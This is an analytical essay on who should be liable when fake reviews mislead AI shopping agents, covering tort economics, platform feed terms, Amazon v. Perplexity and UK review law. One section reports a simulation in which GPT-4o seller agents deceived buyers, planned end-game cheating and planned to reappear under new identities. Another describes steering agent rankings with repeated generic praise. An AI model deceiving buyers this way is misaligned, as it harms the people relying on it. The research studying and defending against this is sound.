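Negligence also gives a careful firm no reason to do less of a risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of drivers who take due care but drive too much, because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen. An agent operator that had met its cleaning duty could likewise start recommending restaurants in cities where fakes are common and the model has little information. Strict liability would make the operator weigh the remaining harm before it expanded. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, compare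 the two kinds of liability for platforms that earn money from advertising or data, where more users increase both revenue and harm.

### The cheapest place to clean

Now suppose that five such operators buy their reviews from one supplier, which has the reviewers' account records and could do the same cleaning for $100,000. This would prevent 60,000 bad recommendations across the five operators. If each operator cleaned its own data, they would spend $1.5 million in total to prevent the same ones.

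In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, calls this a justifiably influential simplification. The cheapest avoider can be the person who caused the harm, the victim or a third party. In the example it is the supplier, which would clean its data under a much smaller threat of liability than an operator would. Even if the supplier lost nothing itself from bad recommendations, an expected liability of $1.67 for each would be enough to justify spending $100,000 on cleaning. That is equivalent to about a 4% chance of paying $40, compared with the 50% chance needed to persuade an operator.

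Others can avoid some errors more cheaply than the supplier can. The supplier can't control an agent that summarizes accurate complaints as "spotless", and false articles that an agent finds by searching the open web may not have passed through any supplier. An operator that decides which sites to read may be best placed to avoid those articles. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed asking which party is best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Under this test, a court would have to choose the right party but not calculate the right amount of cleaning.

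Choosing which party to hold liable still requires facts about costs. Posner mainly criticized Calabresi for condemning the negligence system without studying how it worked in practice. Posner also cites research finding that negligence liability reduces accidents, including car accidents. That research supports the general idea that liability changes behavior, but it doesn't measure how much a review platform would have to spend to find fakes.

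### Why operators might not pay the supplier to clean

In the example, the operators have a reason to pay for cleaning even without liability. Cleaning would save each of the five operators $60,000 of its own losses, or $300,000 in total, and the supplier needs only $100,000 to do it. If each operator paid $20,000, everyone would be better off. Even two operators could cover the cost out of their savings.

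The deal can fail because each operator would prefer the others to pay. If the supplier sends the same clean feed to everyone, an operator that pays nothing benefits as much as the rest. The supplier could withhold the clean version from operators that don't pay, but only if the operators can tell the two versions apart.

Shavell's 1980 article uses food poisoning at restaurants to illustrate the problem. If customers know the average risk but can't tell which restaurants are safer, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, because customers would simply choose a cheaper one. No restaurant can recover what it spends on extra care, so none takes enough care.

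A supplier of clean reviews is in the same position. If operators can't tell its feed from a dirty one, they'll pay the same for both, and the supplier would earn nothing extra for the $100,000 it spent on cleaning. Even an operator willing to pay more would have to trust that the supplier had cleaned the data.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) reaches a related result for shopping platforms. In its model, buyers pay less on a careless platform if they can see how much effort it makes to find harmful sellers and they take the whole harm into account. The platform then earns less from sellers, so it has enough reason to be careful without liability, and liability could make it take too much care. If buyers can't see the effort, liability is useful even when they understand the risks perfectly. Users of shopping agents are closer to the second case, since they rarely know which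 reviews the agent read or how anyone checked them.

### When two firms should take care

Making only the supplier liable can leave the operator with too little reason to check the data itself. Suppose the supplier has cleaned its feed, but one operator still makes 8,000 bad recommendations. For $60,000, the operator could compare the feed with other sources and prevent 2,000 of them, saving buyers $80,000. The comparison is worth its cost, but if only the supplier is liable, the operator won't pay for it, because it would reduce the operator's own losses by only $10,000.

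Splitting the loss doesn't necessarily solve this. If the operator had to pay half of each buyer's loss, it would save $25 on each recommendation, including its own $5, for a total of $50,000, which is still less than the cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that fixed shares generally give both parties too little incentive, because each pays for its own care but receives only part of the benefit.

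In the standard two-party model, negligence works better. The injurer takes due care to avoid liability, and the victim, who then bears the remaining losses, has a reason to be careful too. That result doesn't carry over directly to agents, because when a careful supplier escapes liability, the loss falls on the buyer rather than the operator. The operator would need its own standard of care, such as a duty to compare sources, in addition to the supplier's duty to remove fakes.

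*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) offers another argument for making both firms liable. It simulates a market for data and varies the share of liability that falls on the buyer. It argues that liable buyers have strong reasons to look after the data once they have it, and that sellers are more willing to deal with them. One of its legal models is US health-privacy law, which makes firms that handle a hospital's data directly liable. The result may be weaker for reviews, because a buyer can protect a medical record after buying it but may be unable to find a fake review that the supplier missed.

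### Firms that can't pay

Liability should fall first on whoever wrote the fakes. If the manager of the Lisbon hotel had to pay for all the harm his dozen reviews caused, he would have little reason to write them, and Hua and Spier conclude that platforms wouldn't need to be liable as well. But a court may not find him, or his business may have too little money to pay. Economists call such a wrongdoer "judgment-proof".

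A small data supplier can be judgment-proof too. Suppose the supplier in the example is certain to be liable for the $4 million of harm that reaches buyers through the five operators, but its owners would lose only $80,000 if it went bankrupt. They have no reason to spend $100,000 on cleaning to avoid that loss, and they still wouldn't if the damages were $40 million. Shavell lists several responses, including minimum assets for firms entering the business, safety regulation, and liability for another party that has some control over the one that can't pay.

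In Hua and Spier's model, a platform can use that control by charging merchants a fee and by spending money to find and block dishonest ones, who earn more from each sale than honest merchants do. If dishonest merchants already have to pay for enough of the harm they cause, a higher fee drives them away first. If they pay for very little of it, a higher fee drives away honest merchants first, so the platform has to look for the dishonest ones. In the version of the model where users can't refuse individual dealings, a platform without liability won't spend money looking for them.

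Making a platform pay for harm that merchants can't cover gives it a reason to screen merchants, but the best payment may be less than the full amount. The platform doesn't bear the profit a merchant loses when it is blocked, so full liability could lead the platform to block too many merchants. Even so, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that economics no longer justifies broadly shielding platforms from liability. They point out that platforms can profit from bad actors and can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm.

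Some models lead to the opposite conclusion. In Yasui's model, which Hua and Spier discuss, a liable platform compensates buyers, who then care less about how safe each seller is. Sellers therefore gain less from a good reputation and may take less care. Similarly, if an agent operator refunded every disappointing hotel stay, travelers would have less reason to avoid bad hotels. The model seems to fit hotels that care about their future reputation better than hotels willing to deceive one-time visitors.

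A large operator could also avoid liability by using suppliers that have little to lose. Hua and Spier note that companies sometimes use subcontractors for this reason. An operator that is liable only for reviews it collects itself might instead buy reviews from a small outside firm, even if that firm is worse at finding fakes.

### When it pays not to look

If a firm is liable only for fakes it knew about, checking its data can increase its liability. Suppose the operator in the example can use free screening software that prevents the same 12,000 bad recommendations. The software also flags some reviews that the operator leaves in because it isn't sure they are fake. Half of the remaining 8,000 bad recommendations are based on these reviews.

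A buyer's lawyer could use the flags as evidence that the operator knew. If the expected liability is $20 for each of these 4,000 recommendations, screening creates $80,000 of liability but saves the operator only $60,000 of its own losses. An operator that never screened would not face this liability. It would therefore be $20,000 better off, even though screening is free and would spare buyers $480,000 of harm.

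Lefouili and Madio describe this problem in the EU's e-Commerce Directive. Unlike Section 230 in the US, the directive had no "Good Samaritan" clause protecting firms that remove objectionable material in good faith. Earlier work they cite concluded that this gave platforms "perverse incentives" not to monitor activity. Hua and Spier note that under the EU's newer Digital Services Act, a platform may still avoid liability for illegal content it doesn't know about. If the platform learns of the content, it can keep that protection by removing the content quickly.

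The same incentive could affect other firms in the supply chain. A platform might offer its customers a fraud score for each review, and an operator might prefer not to receive it. The platform would then have less reason to calculate the scores. The reviews would be no cleaner, and each firm could truthfully say it didn't know that any particular review was fake.

A "should have known" test gives a firm less reason to stay ignorant, but it works less well if the warning signs appear only after screening that the law doesn't require. Liability for failing to take reasonable steps would reduce the advantage of ignorance further, since not looking would itself be a violation. The law could also prevent lawyers from using a firm's good-faith screening as evidence against it, but a firm that found obvious fakes and kept selling them shouldn't get that protection.

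### How large a fine should a firm expect?

A regulator may be more effective than private lawsuits when small losses are spread over many buyers. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether wrongdoers can pay, how often they escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Private lawsuits over fake reviews look weak on at least two of these, because fraudulent merchants may not be able to pay and few buyers will sue over $40. But firms probably know more than a regulator about the cost of cleaning their data, which is an argument against detailed rules.

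A regulator's fine affects a firm's decision only if the firm has some idea of what to expect. The maximum of $53,088 per violation was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), but the total fine depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose the 20,000 bad recommendations in the example are based on 500 fake reviews. The table assumes that a law covers the operator's conduct. It also assumes that cleaning removes 60% of the violations in the first two rows and fully complies with the law in the other two.

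| What counts as one violation | Violations in a year | Maximum total fine | Chance of the maximum at which cleaning pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bad recommendation | 20,000 | $1.06 billion | 1 in 2,650 |
| Each fake review | 500 | $26.5 million | 1 in 66 |
| Each day without cleaning | 365 | $19.4 million | 1 in 81 |
| The whole failure to clean | 1 | $53,088 | Cleaning never pays |

Different ways of counting violations have some legal support. A court document on Docket Alarm cites a 1986 decision that treated each improper debt-collection letter as a separate violation. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) says that each day may count separately if a company continuously fails to comply with a rule. It adds that a strict count often produces a sum almost nobody could pay, so the FTC and the courts have a lot of freedom to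 choose a smaller one. The FTC often starts settlement talks near the maximum but doesn't routinely impose it.

Past cases offer little guidance on the size of fines. JD Supra's *Money Money Money* notes that few court decisions have examined in depth how large an FTC fine should be, and that the possible amount per violation runs from a fraction of a penny to about $52,000, the maximum at the time. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Reminds District Court* reported that in January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a $28.6 million penalty the FTC had won in a telemarketing case. A lawyer in the example would struggle to say whether the operator's expected liability was above or below $20 per bad recommendation.

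The uncertainty can also lead a firm to clean too much. Suppose a second round of cleaning would cost $400,000 and prevent another 4,000 bad recommendations, worth only $160,000 to buyers. If the operator feared a 1 in 500 chance of the maximum fine for each bad recommendation, its expected liability would be $106 per bad recommendation, and the second round would save it about $445,000. Agents' users might then pay for the extra cleaning through higher prices.

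The FTC values penalties because they can exceed what a wrongdoer earned, which makes misconduct unprofitable. This makes sense for a hotel manager who writes fake reviews, since deterring him more than necessary does no harm. But for a platform that misses some fakes among millions of honest reviews, the easiest way to reduce the risk of a penalty may be to delete more reviews, both fake and honest.

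### Deleting honest reviews

Suppose the operator can make its filter stricter at no extra cost. The stricter filter prevents another 4,000 bad recommendations, which is worth $160,000 to buyers. But it also removes so many honest reviews that 50,000 other users get slightly worse recommendations and lose $5 each, or $250,000 in total. The stricter filter therefore causes a net loss of $90,000.

The operator may use it anyway. With expected liability of $20 per bad recommendation, it saves $100,000 on the 4,000 bad recommendations. If its lost business is the same share of users' losses as before, the worse recommendations cost it about $31,000. It gains almost $69,000 overall, while the public loses $90,000. Without liability, the operator would save only $20,000 on the bad recommendations and would leave the filter alone. The $20 liability that made the first round of cleaning worthwhile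 also leads the operator to delete too much, because it is liable for fakes it keeps but not for honest reviews it removes.

Hua and Spier also consider mistakes, but in their model mistakes are, if anything, a reason for more liability. A platform that wrongly blocks an honest merchant loses the merchant's fees, so it becomes reluctant to block anyone. Reviewers usually don't pay fees. If a platform deletes an honest guest's complaint about the nightclub next to the Lisbon hotel, it loses no revenue directly, and the hotel is unlikely to object. Platforms are therefore probably more likely to delete too many reviews than to block too many merchants.

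Honest reviewers who resemble fake ones would lose most. A guest who opens an account, writes two enthusiastic sentences and never uses it again may look like someone the hotel paid. A small guesthouse with 12 reviews would suffer more from losing six than a chain hotel with 2,000 would from losing 100. An agent operator could make this worse by recommending only well-known hotels, whose many reviews are harder to distort. Its agent would repeat fewer fake reviews, but travelers would hear less about good small hotels.

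A law could reduce the problem by letting reviewers challenge deletions, or by judging a firm on how many honest reviews it removes as well as how many fakes it misses. Either would make cleaning more expensive. If appeals cost the operator in the example another $60,000 a year, the first round would cost $360,000. That is still less than the $480,000 it saves buyers, but the expected liability needed to make the operator clean its data would rise from $20 to $25 per bad recommendation.

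## What do contracts, reputation and technical checks achieve without new liability?

Contracts, reputation and technical checks work fairly well against a merchant's wrong price but poorly against a convincing fake review. Agent operators can already require accurate data from merchants that supply it directly, and can drop merchants that cheat. But much of what an agent reads comes from websites whose owners have no contract with the operator. Tests also suggest that neither people nor language models can reliably recognize a fake review from its wording.

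### The case that operators will clean their data anyway

An agent operator wants users to return every week, while a hotel may see a guest only once. In the earlier worked example, cleaning the data broke even if each bad recommendation it prevented saved the operator $25. Suppose each subscriber brings in $200 a year after costs. If one misled user in eight canceled for a year, the operator would lose an average of $25 per bad recommendation, so cleaning would break even without any threat of liability.

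Large operators can also put pressure on merchants. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, forbid fake reviews, fabricated endorsements and inflated follower counts. Because they let OpenAI remove a listing for any reason, it doesn't have to persuade a court that the merchant should have known a review was fake. A merchant that gets many of its customers through ChatGPT would lose far more from removal than from refunding one buyer. The policies also exclude dietary supplements, where FORGE's invented brands did particularly well.

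Payment companies also add some pressure. OpenAI won't list certain products, including charter flights, timeshares and cruise tickets, because payment networks commonly restrict them. It describes these as having a high risk of chargebacks, which are payments that the customer's bank reverses after a complaint. Enough complaints from buyers can therefore affect what an agent offers without any lawsuit.

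The threat of losing customers gives an operator little reason to fix bad data that its rivals share, because even users who blame the agent will switch only if they expect a rival to do better. If five agents license the same reviews, all five may call the noisy Lisbon hotel quiet, and a user who switches gains nothing. Outside testers such as Which? can help by comparing agents' summaries with the original reviews, but they can't easily tell whether those reviews are genuine either.

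### What merchants promise, and to whom

Merchants make broad contractual promises to operators. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026) requires a merchant that sends product data to guarantee that the information "is and will remain complete, correct and current". The guarantee applies whether or not the merchant knows of an error. If strangers' fake reviews inflate the star rating that a kettle shop sends, the shop is safe under the Consumer Review Rule, but OpenAI could argue that the rating is incorrect and the shop has broken its contract. The shop could reply that the rating is a correct average of the reviews it received.

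The merchant must also indemnify OpenAI (pay its costs, including legal fees) if anyone else brings a claim over the merchant's data. OpenAI's liability to the merchant is capped at $1,000. If ChatGPT wrongly describes a kettle as noisy despite the maker's accurate data, the maker could lose much more than that in sales.

An indemnity moves liability from one firm to another but doesn't create any. If a misled buyer has no good claim against OpenAI, or has one but won't sue over a $40 kettle, the merchant has nothing to reimburse. OpenAI could bring its own claim against the merchant for breaking the guarantee, but only in arbitration. Since OpenAI loses little from one bad recommendation, removing the listing is cheaper than bringing a claim.

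If a new law made operators liable, the same clause would pass much of the cost back to merchants. That would be useful for wrong prices, which merchants can correct more cheaply than anyone else. It could also give operators less reason to check the data themselves, except where a merchant could not afford to pay.

Buyers get almost none of this protection. OpenAI's merchant terms exclude "third-party beneficiaries", so a buyer can't enforce the merchant's promise of accuracy. According to ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Warranties*, a summary of OpenAI's user terms, the buyer's own contract with OpenAI offers the service "as is" with no guarantee of accuracy, though such broad disclaimers may be partly ineffective in EU consumer contracts. A buyer can still complain to the merchant about the sale itself.

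Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, which covers checkout in Google services such as AI Mode, similarly makes the merchant responsible for supplying prices, availability and other item information. Between Google and the merchant, Google has no responsibility for any problem with an order.

OpenAI's terms require merchants to help fix any discrepancy OpenAI finds between their feed and their website. This may be the most practical clause in the terms, though it is less prominent than others. Software can make the comparison cheaply and should catch many outdated prices, but it won't catch a false rating that appears in both places.

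### What the feeds reveal about reviews

OpenAI's standard product feed has optional fields for review count and average rating, but none for review text. If the kettle shop's staff post a dozen fake five-star reviews, both numbers go up, but the feed doesn't show who wrote the reviews, when they were posted or whether the writers bought the kettle.

Google requires much more in its program for showing product ratings. Its *Product Ratings policies* say a retailer must send all its reviews, including the bad ones, at least once a month and may not delete old ones from the feed. A merchant that sends only favorable reviews to an agent seems to fall outside the Consumer Review Rule's ban on suppression, but a retailer that sent only favorable reviews to Google would break these policies. Google also forbids turning answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether customers would buy again,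 into a star rating, which is close to what the FTC accused Sitejabber of doing.

Meta's *Product Review Feed Schema* also has fields that describe how a review came about. The table compares the three feeds.

| Feed | Review data | Rewards for reviewers | Proof of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard product feed | Optional count and average rating | No field | No field |
| Google's Product Ratings | All of the retailer's reviews | Retailer must flag them | Reviews may come only from buyers |
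| Meta's review feed | Individual reviews | Required field | Optional field |

Google requires at least 50 reviews before a retailer can take part by uploading a feed. This minimum makes it harder for a new shop to join with a handful of fake reviews, but it also keeps out honest small shops. Google uses software and people to enforce its policies, and it can block a whole feed or suspend an account. These sanctions could deter a retailer that relies on Google for customers more than many fines would, if the retailer expects to be caught.

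The software that sends a retailer's reviews to Google may apply the rules more loosely. Judge.me collects reviews for online shops, and its help page *Product Ratings feed for Google Shopping* says that its feed includes certain types of written reviews whether or not they are verified. This doesn't necessarily break Google's rule, since an unverified review may still come from a real buyer, but Google can't rely on the rule alone to know that each reviewer bought the product. The feed also includes reviews that the shop has hidden from its own page, which makes it harder for shops to suppress reviews.

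### Pages that come with no contract

A merchant's guarantee covers only the data that the merchant submits. When an agent opens a forum thread or a blog, the page's owner usually has no contract with the agent's operator and may not know that the agent visited. Without a contract, the operator can stop reading the site but has no guarantee to claim on.

Bazaarvoice's *How to get ChatGPT to recommend your product* reports that about 88% of product offers in ChatGPT came from product pages on the web rather than from feeds, and that the share was about 76% even for merchants with a working feed. Bazaarvoice sells review software to merchants, so it gains if they invest in their product pages, and its figures count offers rather than reviews. Still, the figures suggest that a guarantee limited to feeds would miss most of the material behind ChatGPT's shopping results.

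A search engine can impose conditions on web pages without a contract, because most site owners want visitors. Seoteric's *Google's Updated Guidelines on Review Snippet Structured Data* says that Google forbids fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones in the hidden labels that let it show star ratings in search results. An agent operator could similarly refuse to use ratings from sites that broke its conditions. That threat would do little to deter someone who puts up a site for three days to promote an invented wristband.

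### When a source refuses access

Some sites don't want agents to read them. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

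Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. It argued that Comet violated its terms of service, made shopping worse and created privacy risks. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also complained that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before charging advertisers.

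A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), then threw it out on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's site and that the assistant is a tool following the user's instructions, according to Retail Insight Network. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents.

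Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but on 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The case continues because the court ruled only on the preliminary injunction. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon has also blocked Meta's AI system, Muse, from its store.

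The ruling gives an operator less reason to license a shop's reviews if its agent can read them whenever its user asks. Such a license could include terms on screening or corrections. Amazon gives Perplexity no guarantee about the reviews that Comet finds. But the court's reasoning may not extend to an operator that copies reviews in bulk for later use, because no particular user has asked it to visit each page.

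Technical blocking can also make an agent's data worse. An agent that can't open Amazon's reviews of a kettle may have to rely on forum threads and blogs that anyone can write, while Amazon's own assistant can still read the reviews. A shop with good data can therefore gain customers for its own agent by blocking others, even if shoppers overall get worse advice.

### When a bad recommendation earns money

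An operator that earns a commission on each sale has less to lose from a bad one. Mass Market Retailers reported that OpenAI had introduced a 4% fee on sales. On a $150 purchase, that fee is $6, the same commission that turned the operator's $5 loss into a $1 gain in the earlier example. If the operator had to return the commission whenever the buyer got a refund, it would keep its reason to avoid bad recommendations, but it would still profit when a guest slept badly and didn't complain.

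Commissions can also affect ranking. When OpenAI offered Instant Checkout, it listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors it used to rank merchants selling the same product. The factor did not affect which products ChatGPT recommended. OpenAI no longer lists it, and the current factors include availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller.

Advertising creates a similar conflict. OpenAI states that product results are not ads and that it keeps the two separate. Its product feed has independent settings for search and ad eligibility, which should prevent a merchant from buying a place in the results. But a merchant may both supply data and buy ads. An operator that removes such a merchant for fake reviews also loses an advertiser, and it loses more revenue if the merchant spends more on ads.

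### Reputation in a market of agents

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reputation works when language models do both the selling and the buying. In the simulated market, each seller chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, learned the true quality only after paying, and then gave a thumbs up or down.

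The researchers set prices so that sellers earned more by cheating, and only the fear of bad ratings could make honesty worthwhile. An honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that passed off a low-quality item as a high-quality one earned $6, while the buyer lost $4.

In a second version of the market, sellers could also attach a "warrant", a deposit they lost if a buyer proved the advertising false. For goods advertised as high-quality, the deposit was $8, so a successful challenge turned a cheating seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. A challenge cost the buyer $1. With these numbers, cheating under a warrant earns less than honestly selling a high-quality item if more than one in four cheated buyers challenge.

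| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of falsely advertised goods | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With ratings alone, about 13% of sales were deceptive, compared with 3% when sellers could offer warrants. Honest sellers could use the warrant's deposit to show that they meant what they advertised, and buyers bought more. When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, every seller intended to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. About 63% indicated that they planned to return under a new identity.

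These figures depend heavily on the setup. Both sides used GPT-4o, an old model, and Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times. In separate tests where sellers could message each other and faced financial pressure, deceptive sales in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 per run. Warrants almost eliminated deception when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt. They made little difference during a price war, when there were 8.0 deceptive sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without.

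The simulation measured the reputation of sellers, not of agent operators. A company such as Google can't plan to cheat its users and reappear under another name, but a pop-up merchant or a small data supplier can. In one respect, the test made it easier for reputation to work, because every buyer learned the true quality after the purchase and no outsider could post fake ratings. Reputation should work less well for the Lisbon hotel, whose manager can write some of the ratings himself.

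Firms could adopt warrants by contract, without new law. A merchant could deposit money with an operator and lose it if its price proved wrong, which a buyer could show with a screenshot. A review platform could do the same for its reviews, but proving that a stranger invented a hotel stay would cost far more than the $1 in the simulation, and the deposit would deter nobody if few buyers brought challenges.

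### Recognizing a fake by its wording

An operator that can't rely on its suppliers could try to filter out fake reviews itself. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people and language models can tell genuine product reviews from ones written by a model. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the language models did equally badly or worse.

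People were suspicious of very positive reviews and more easily fooled by fake negative ones, so a hotel manager might fool more people by attacking a competitor than by praising his own rooms. The models tended to believe that most reviews were genuine and judged them partly by superficial features such as length. An agent that reads reviews without further help may therefore be too trusting.

Detectors trained for the task can do better. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a trained model was good at identifying machine-written reviews that people missed. They also cite later work suggesting that such detectors may fail when the model that wrote the fakes is unknown. Today's models may be better at spotting fakes than those tested in 2025, but they can also write more convincing ones.

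Even an accurate detector would remove many honest reviews. Suppose one review in ten is fake, the lower limit of a UK government estimate for shopping platforms that the study cites, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the honest reviews. Out of 1,000 reviews, it would flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 90 of the 900 honest ones, so half of the flagged reviews would be honest.

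A detector of machine-written text also estimates whether software wrote a review, which is slightly different from whether the review is fake. A guest who really stayed at the hotel may have used a chatbot to tidy up her complaint about the nightclub, while the manager may have typed his dozen fake reviews by hand.

### Giving repetition less weight

An operator can limit how much fake reviews gain from repetition instead of trying to detect them. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, first showed that repeated praise raises a product's ranking even when it contains no information. Using data from the Chinese shopping platforms JD and Taobao, they took the product that a model had ranked last and added a sentence of generic praise to some of its reviews. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product rose, on both models they tested. The praise moved products up across 20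 product categories.

Their defense has two parts. One searches for a wider range of products, so that the agent doesn't choose only from the few brands that dominate the first results. The other, called Sieve, extracts claims about concrete features from the reviews, drops generic praise and merges claims that mean the same thing. The model then ranks products using the resulting list. Only about 20% of the review text the researchers sampled was about concrete features, so Sieve leaves out most of what the agent would otherwise read. The defense reduced manipulation in tests on a plain language model and four recommendation agents.

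For the Lisbon hotel, Sieve would discard a review that only called the stay wonderful, and it would merge a dozen claims that the rooms are quiet into one. But it would also merge eight honest complaints about the nightclub, so the agent would see one claim of quiet rooms and one of noise, and might not know that more guests had reported the noise. Repetition is valuable evidence when reviewers are independent of each other, but the wording of their reviews rarely proves that they are.

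Hou and colleagues say that Sieve doesn't check whether a claim is true, so one detailed lie can survive. It also works on the text of reviews, so the manager's dozen five-star ratings would still raise the hotel's average, which agents rely on heavily. An operator that adopted the method would have to recalculate the rating or give it less weight, and pay for software to process every candidate's reviews.

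### Proof of purchase and shared warnings

Requiring proof of purchase lets a platform check what the reviewer did instead of judging the text. A language model can write a thousand hotel reviews in minutes without anyone having stayed at the hotels. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to automated fraud unless they can reliably verify purchases.

Requiring proof of purchase makes fake reviews more expensive but not impossible. Suppose a booking site accepts reviews only from its own customers and keeps 15% of each booking. The Lisbon manager could have friends book his $190 rooms, collect 85% from the site and refund his friends in full. Each fake review would cost him $28.50 in commission, and the dozen would cost $342, plus any income he could have earned from real guests. A seller of $4 phone cables paying the same commission would spend only 60 cents per fake, plus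 shipping, so proof of purchase protects buyers of expensive things better than buyers of cheap ones.

Limiting reviews to people who bought through the platform does not stop a real guest from giving five stars in return for a discount. It also excludes honest customers who bought elsewhere, such as a guest who booked directly with the hotel and could have warned others about the noise.

Proof of purchase helps an agent only if the agent receives it. A website may label each review "verified", but OpenAI's standard feed has no field for that label, so a rating based on verified purchases looks the same as any other. Adding a field for the number of verified reviews would be a small change, but operators would still need some way to check the number, since the merchant fills in the feed.

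Firms can also share warnings about suspect reviews. Google's review feed has a spam label, which retailers must apply to reviews they know are machine-written, and another label for reviews whose writers received a reward. Google also forbids the same review from appearing in different retailers' feeds, and because it receives feeds from many retailers, it can look for copies that no single retailer would notice. Tripadvisor and Booking.com could learn more by comparing the accounts behind suspicious reviews, but each would be helping a competitor, and both would have to protect reviewers' personal data.

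Operators that handle purchases could collect better evidence themselves. Google receives the delivery status and tracking number of each order that a user places through its services, under its addendum for Shopify merchants. It could ask those buyers for a review after delivery, knowing that each had bought the product. The reviews would cover only products bought through the agent, and so far most people use agents for advice and buy elsewhere.

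## Have duties on platforms reduced fake reviews?

The evidence so far does not show whether legal duties on platforms have reduced fake reviews. Since April 2025, UK law has required firms that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out, whereas the US rule exempts firms that merely host reviews. By mid-October 2026, the UK regulator had not closed any of its five review cases under that law. Older research suggests that it would help to accept hotel reviews only from people who booked and to delete paid reviews quickly.

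### What the UK law requires

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lists business practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Paragraph 13 of the list, in force since 6 April 2025, bans:

- submitting a fake review or one that hides an incentive, or commissioning someone else to submit or write one
- publishing reviews, or information based on them, in a misleading way
- publishing either without the "reasonable and proportionate steps" needed to prevent and remove fakes, hidden incentives and false review information
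- offering businesses a service that arranges fake reviews or misleading publication, or makes either easier

Suppose Tripadvisor shows a UK traveler the dozen reviews that the Lisbon hotel's manager wrote. Under the US rule, Tripadvisor is only hosting them, but under the UK Act its liability depends on its precautions, whether or not it knew about these particular fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, treats fakes on display as a possible sign that a firm's precautions are inadequate, though one missed fake does not prove a breach.

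In its guidance on the ban, *Fake reviews* (2025), the CMA expects every publisher to have a public policy against fake reviews and to assess how likely they are to appear. If there is a risk, the publisher needs ways to detect, investigate and respond to fakes, and must check regularly that these work. Warning signs include reviewers who share an email or IP address and a sudden spike in very high ratings. Small firms can't use a lack of resources as an excuse, but a shop that publishes only its own customers' reviews may need to do less than a search platform that publishes strangers' reviews of other firms.

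Ignorance is therefore a weak defense, because a firm that never looks for fakes has probably failed to take reasonable steps.

In its guidance, the CMA also warns that removing a genuine negative review can mislead people as much as publishing a fake positive one. While a platform investigates a suspicious review, it can leave the review visible with a label but keep it out of the hotel's average rating.

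The Act defines a consumer review as a review of a product, a business or anything else relevant to a buying decision. It can be a blog post or an opinion in a video, and its author need not be a consumer. The definition therefore seems to include many of the Reddit comments that the US rule leaves out. It would probably also cover the fake expert reviews of the Apollo-9 wristband, if they claimed to describe someone's experience. A false industry ranking that does not claim to describe anyone's experience is harder to classify as a fake review under the Act.

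### Scores, summaries and reposted reviews

The Act also applies to "consumer review information", meaning information derived from or influenced by reviews. The CMA's examples include overall ratings, review counts, rankings and summaries. Under the CMA's guidance, a platform that finds a fake review should correct any information the review has affected, including "AI-generated review summaries".

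If Tripadvisor deleted the manager's dozen reviews, it would also have to lower the hotel's rating from 4.4 back to 4.3 stars and rewrite any summary that called the rooms quiet because of those reviews. Correcting the rating would help agents that receive only the rating.

Publishing includes "disseminating, or otherwise making available, by any means". A firm that reposts reviews from another site is therefore a publisher, and the CMA describes the firm's duty as "non-delegable". The firm can rely on the original site's checks only if it has examined that site's policies and has reasonable grounds to trust them. Otherwise, it may have to take more steps of its own.

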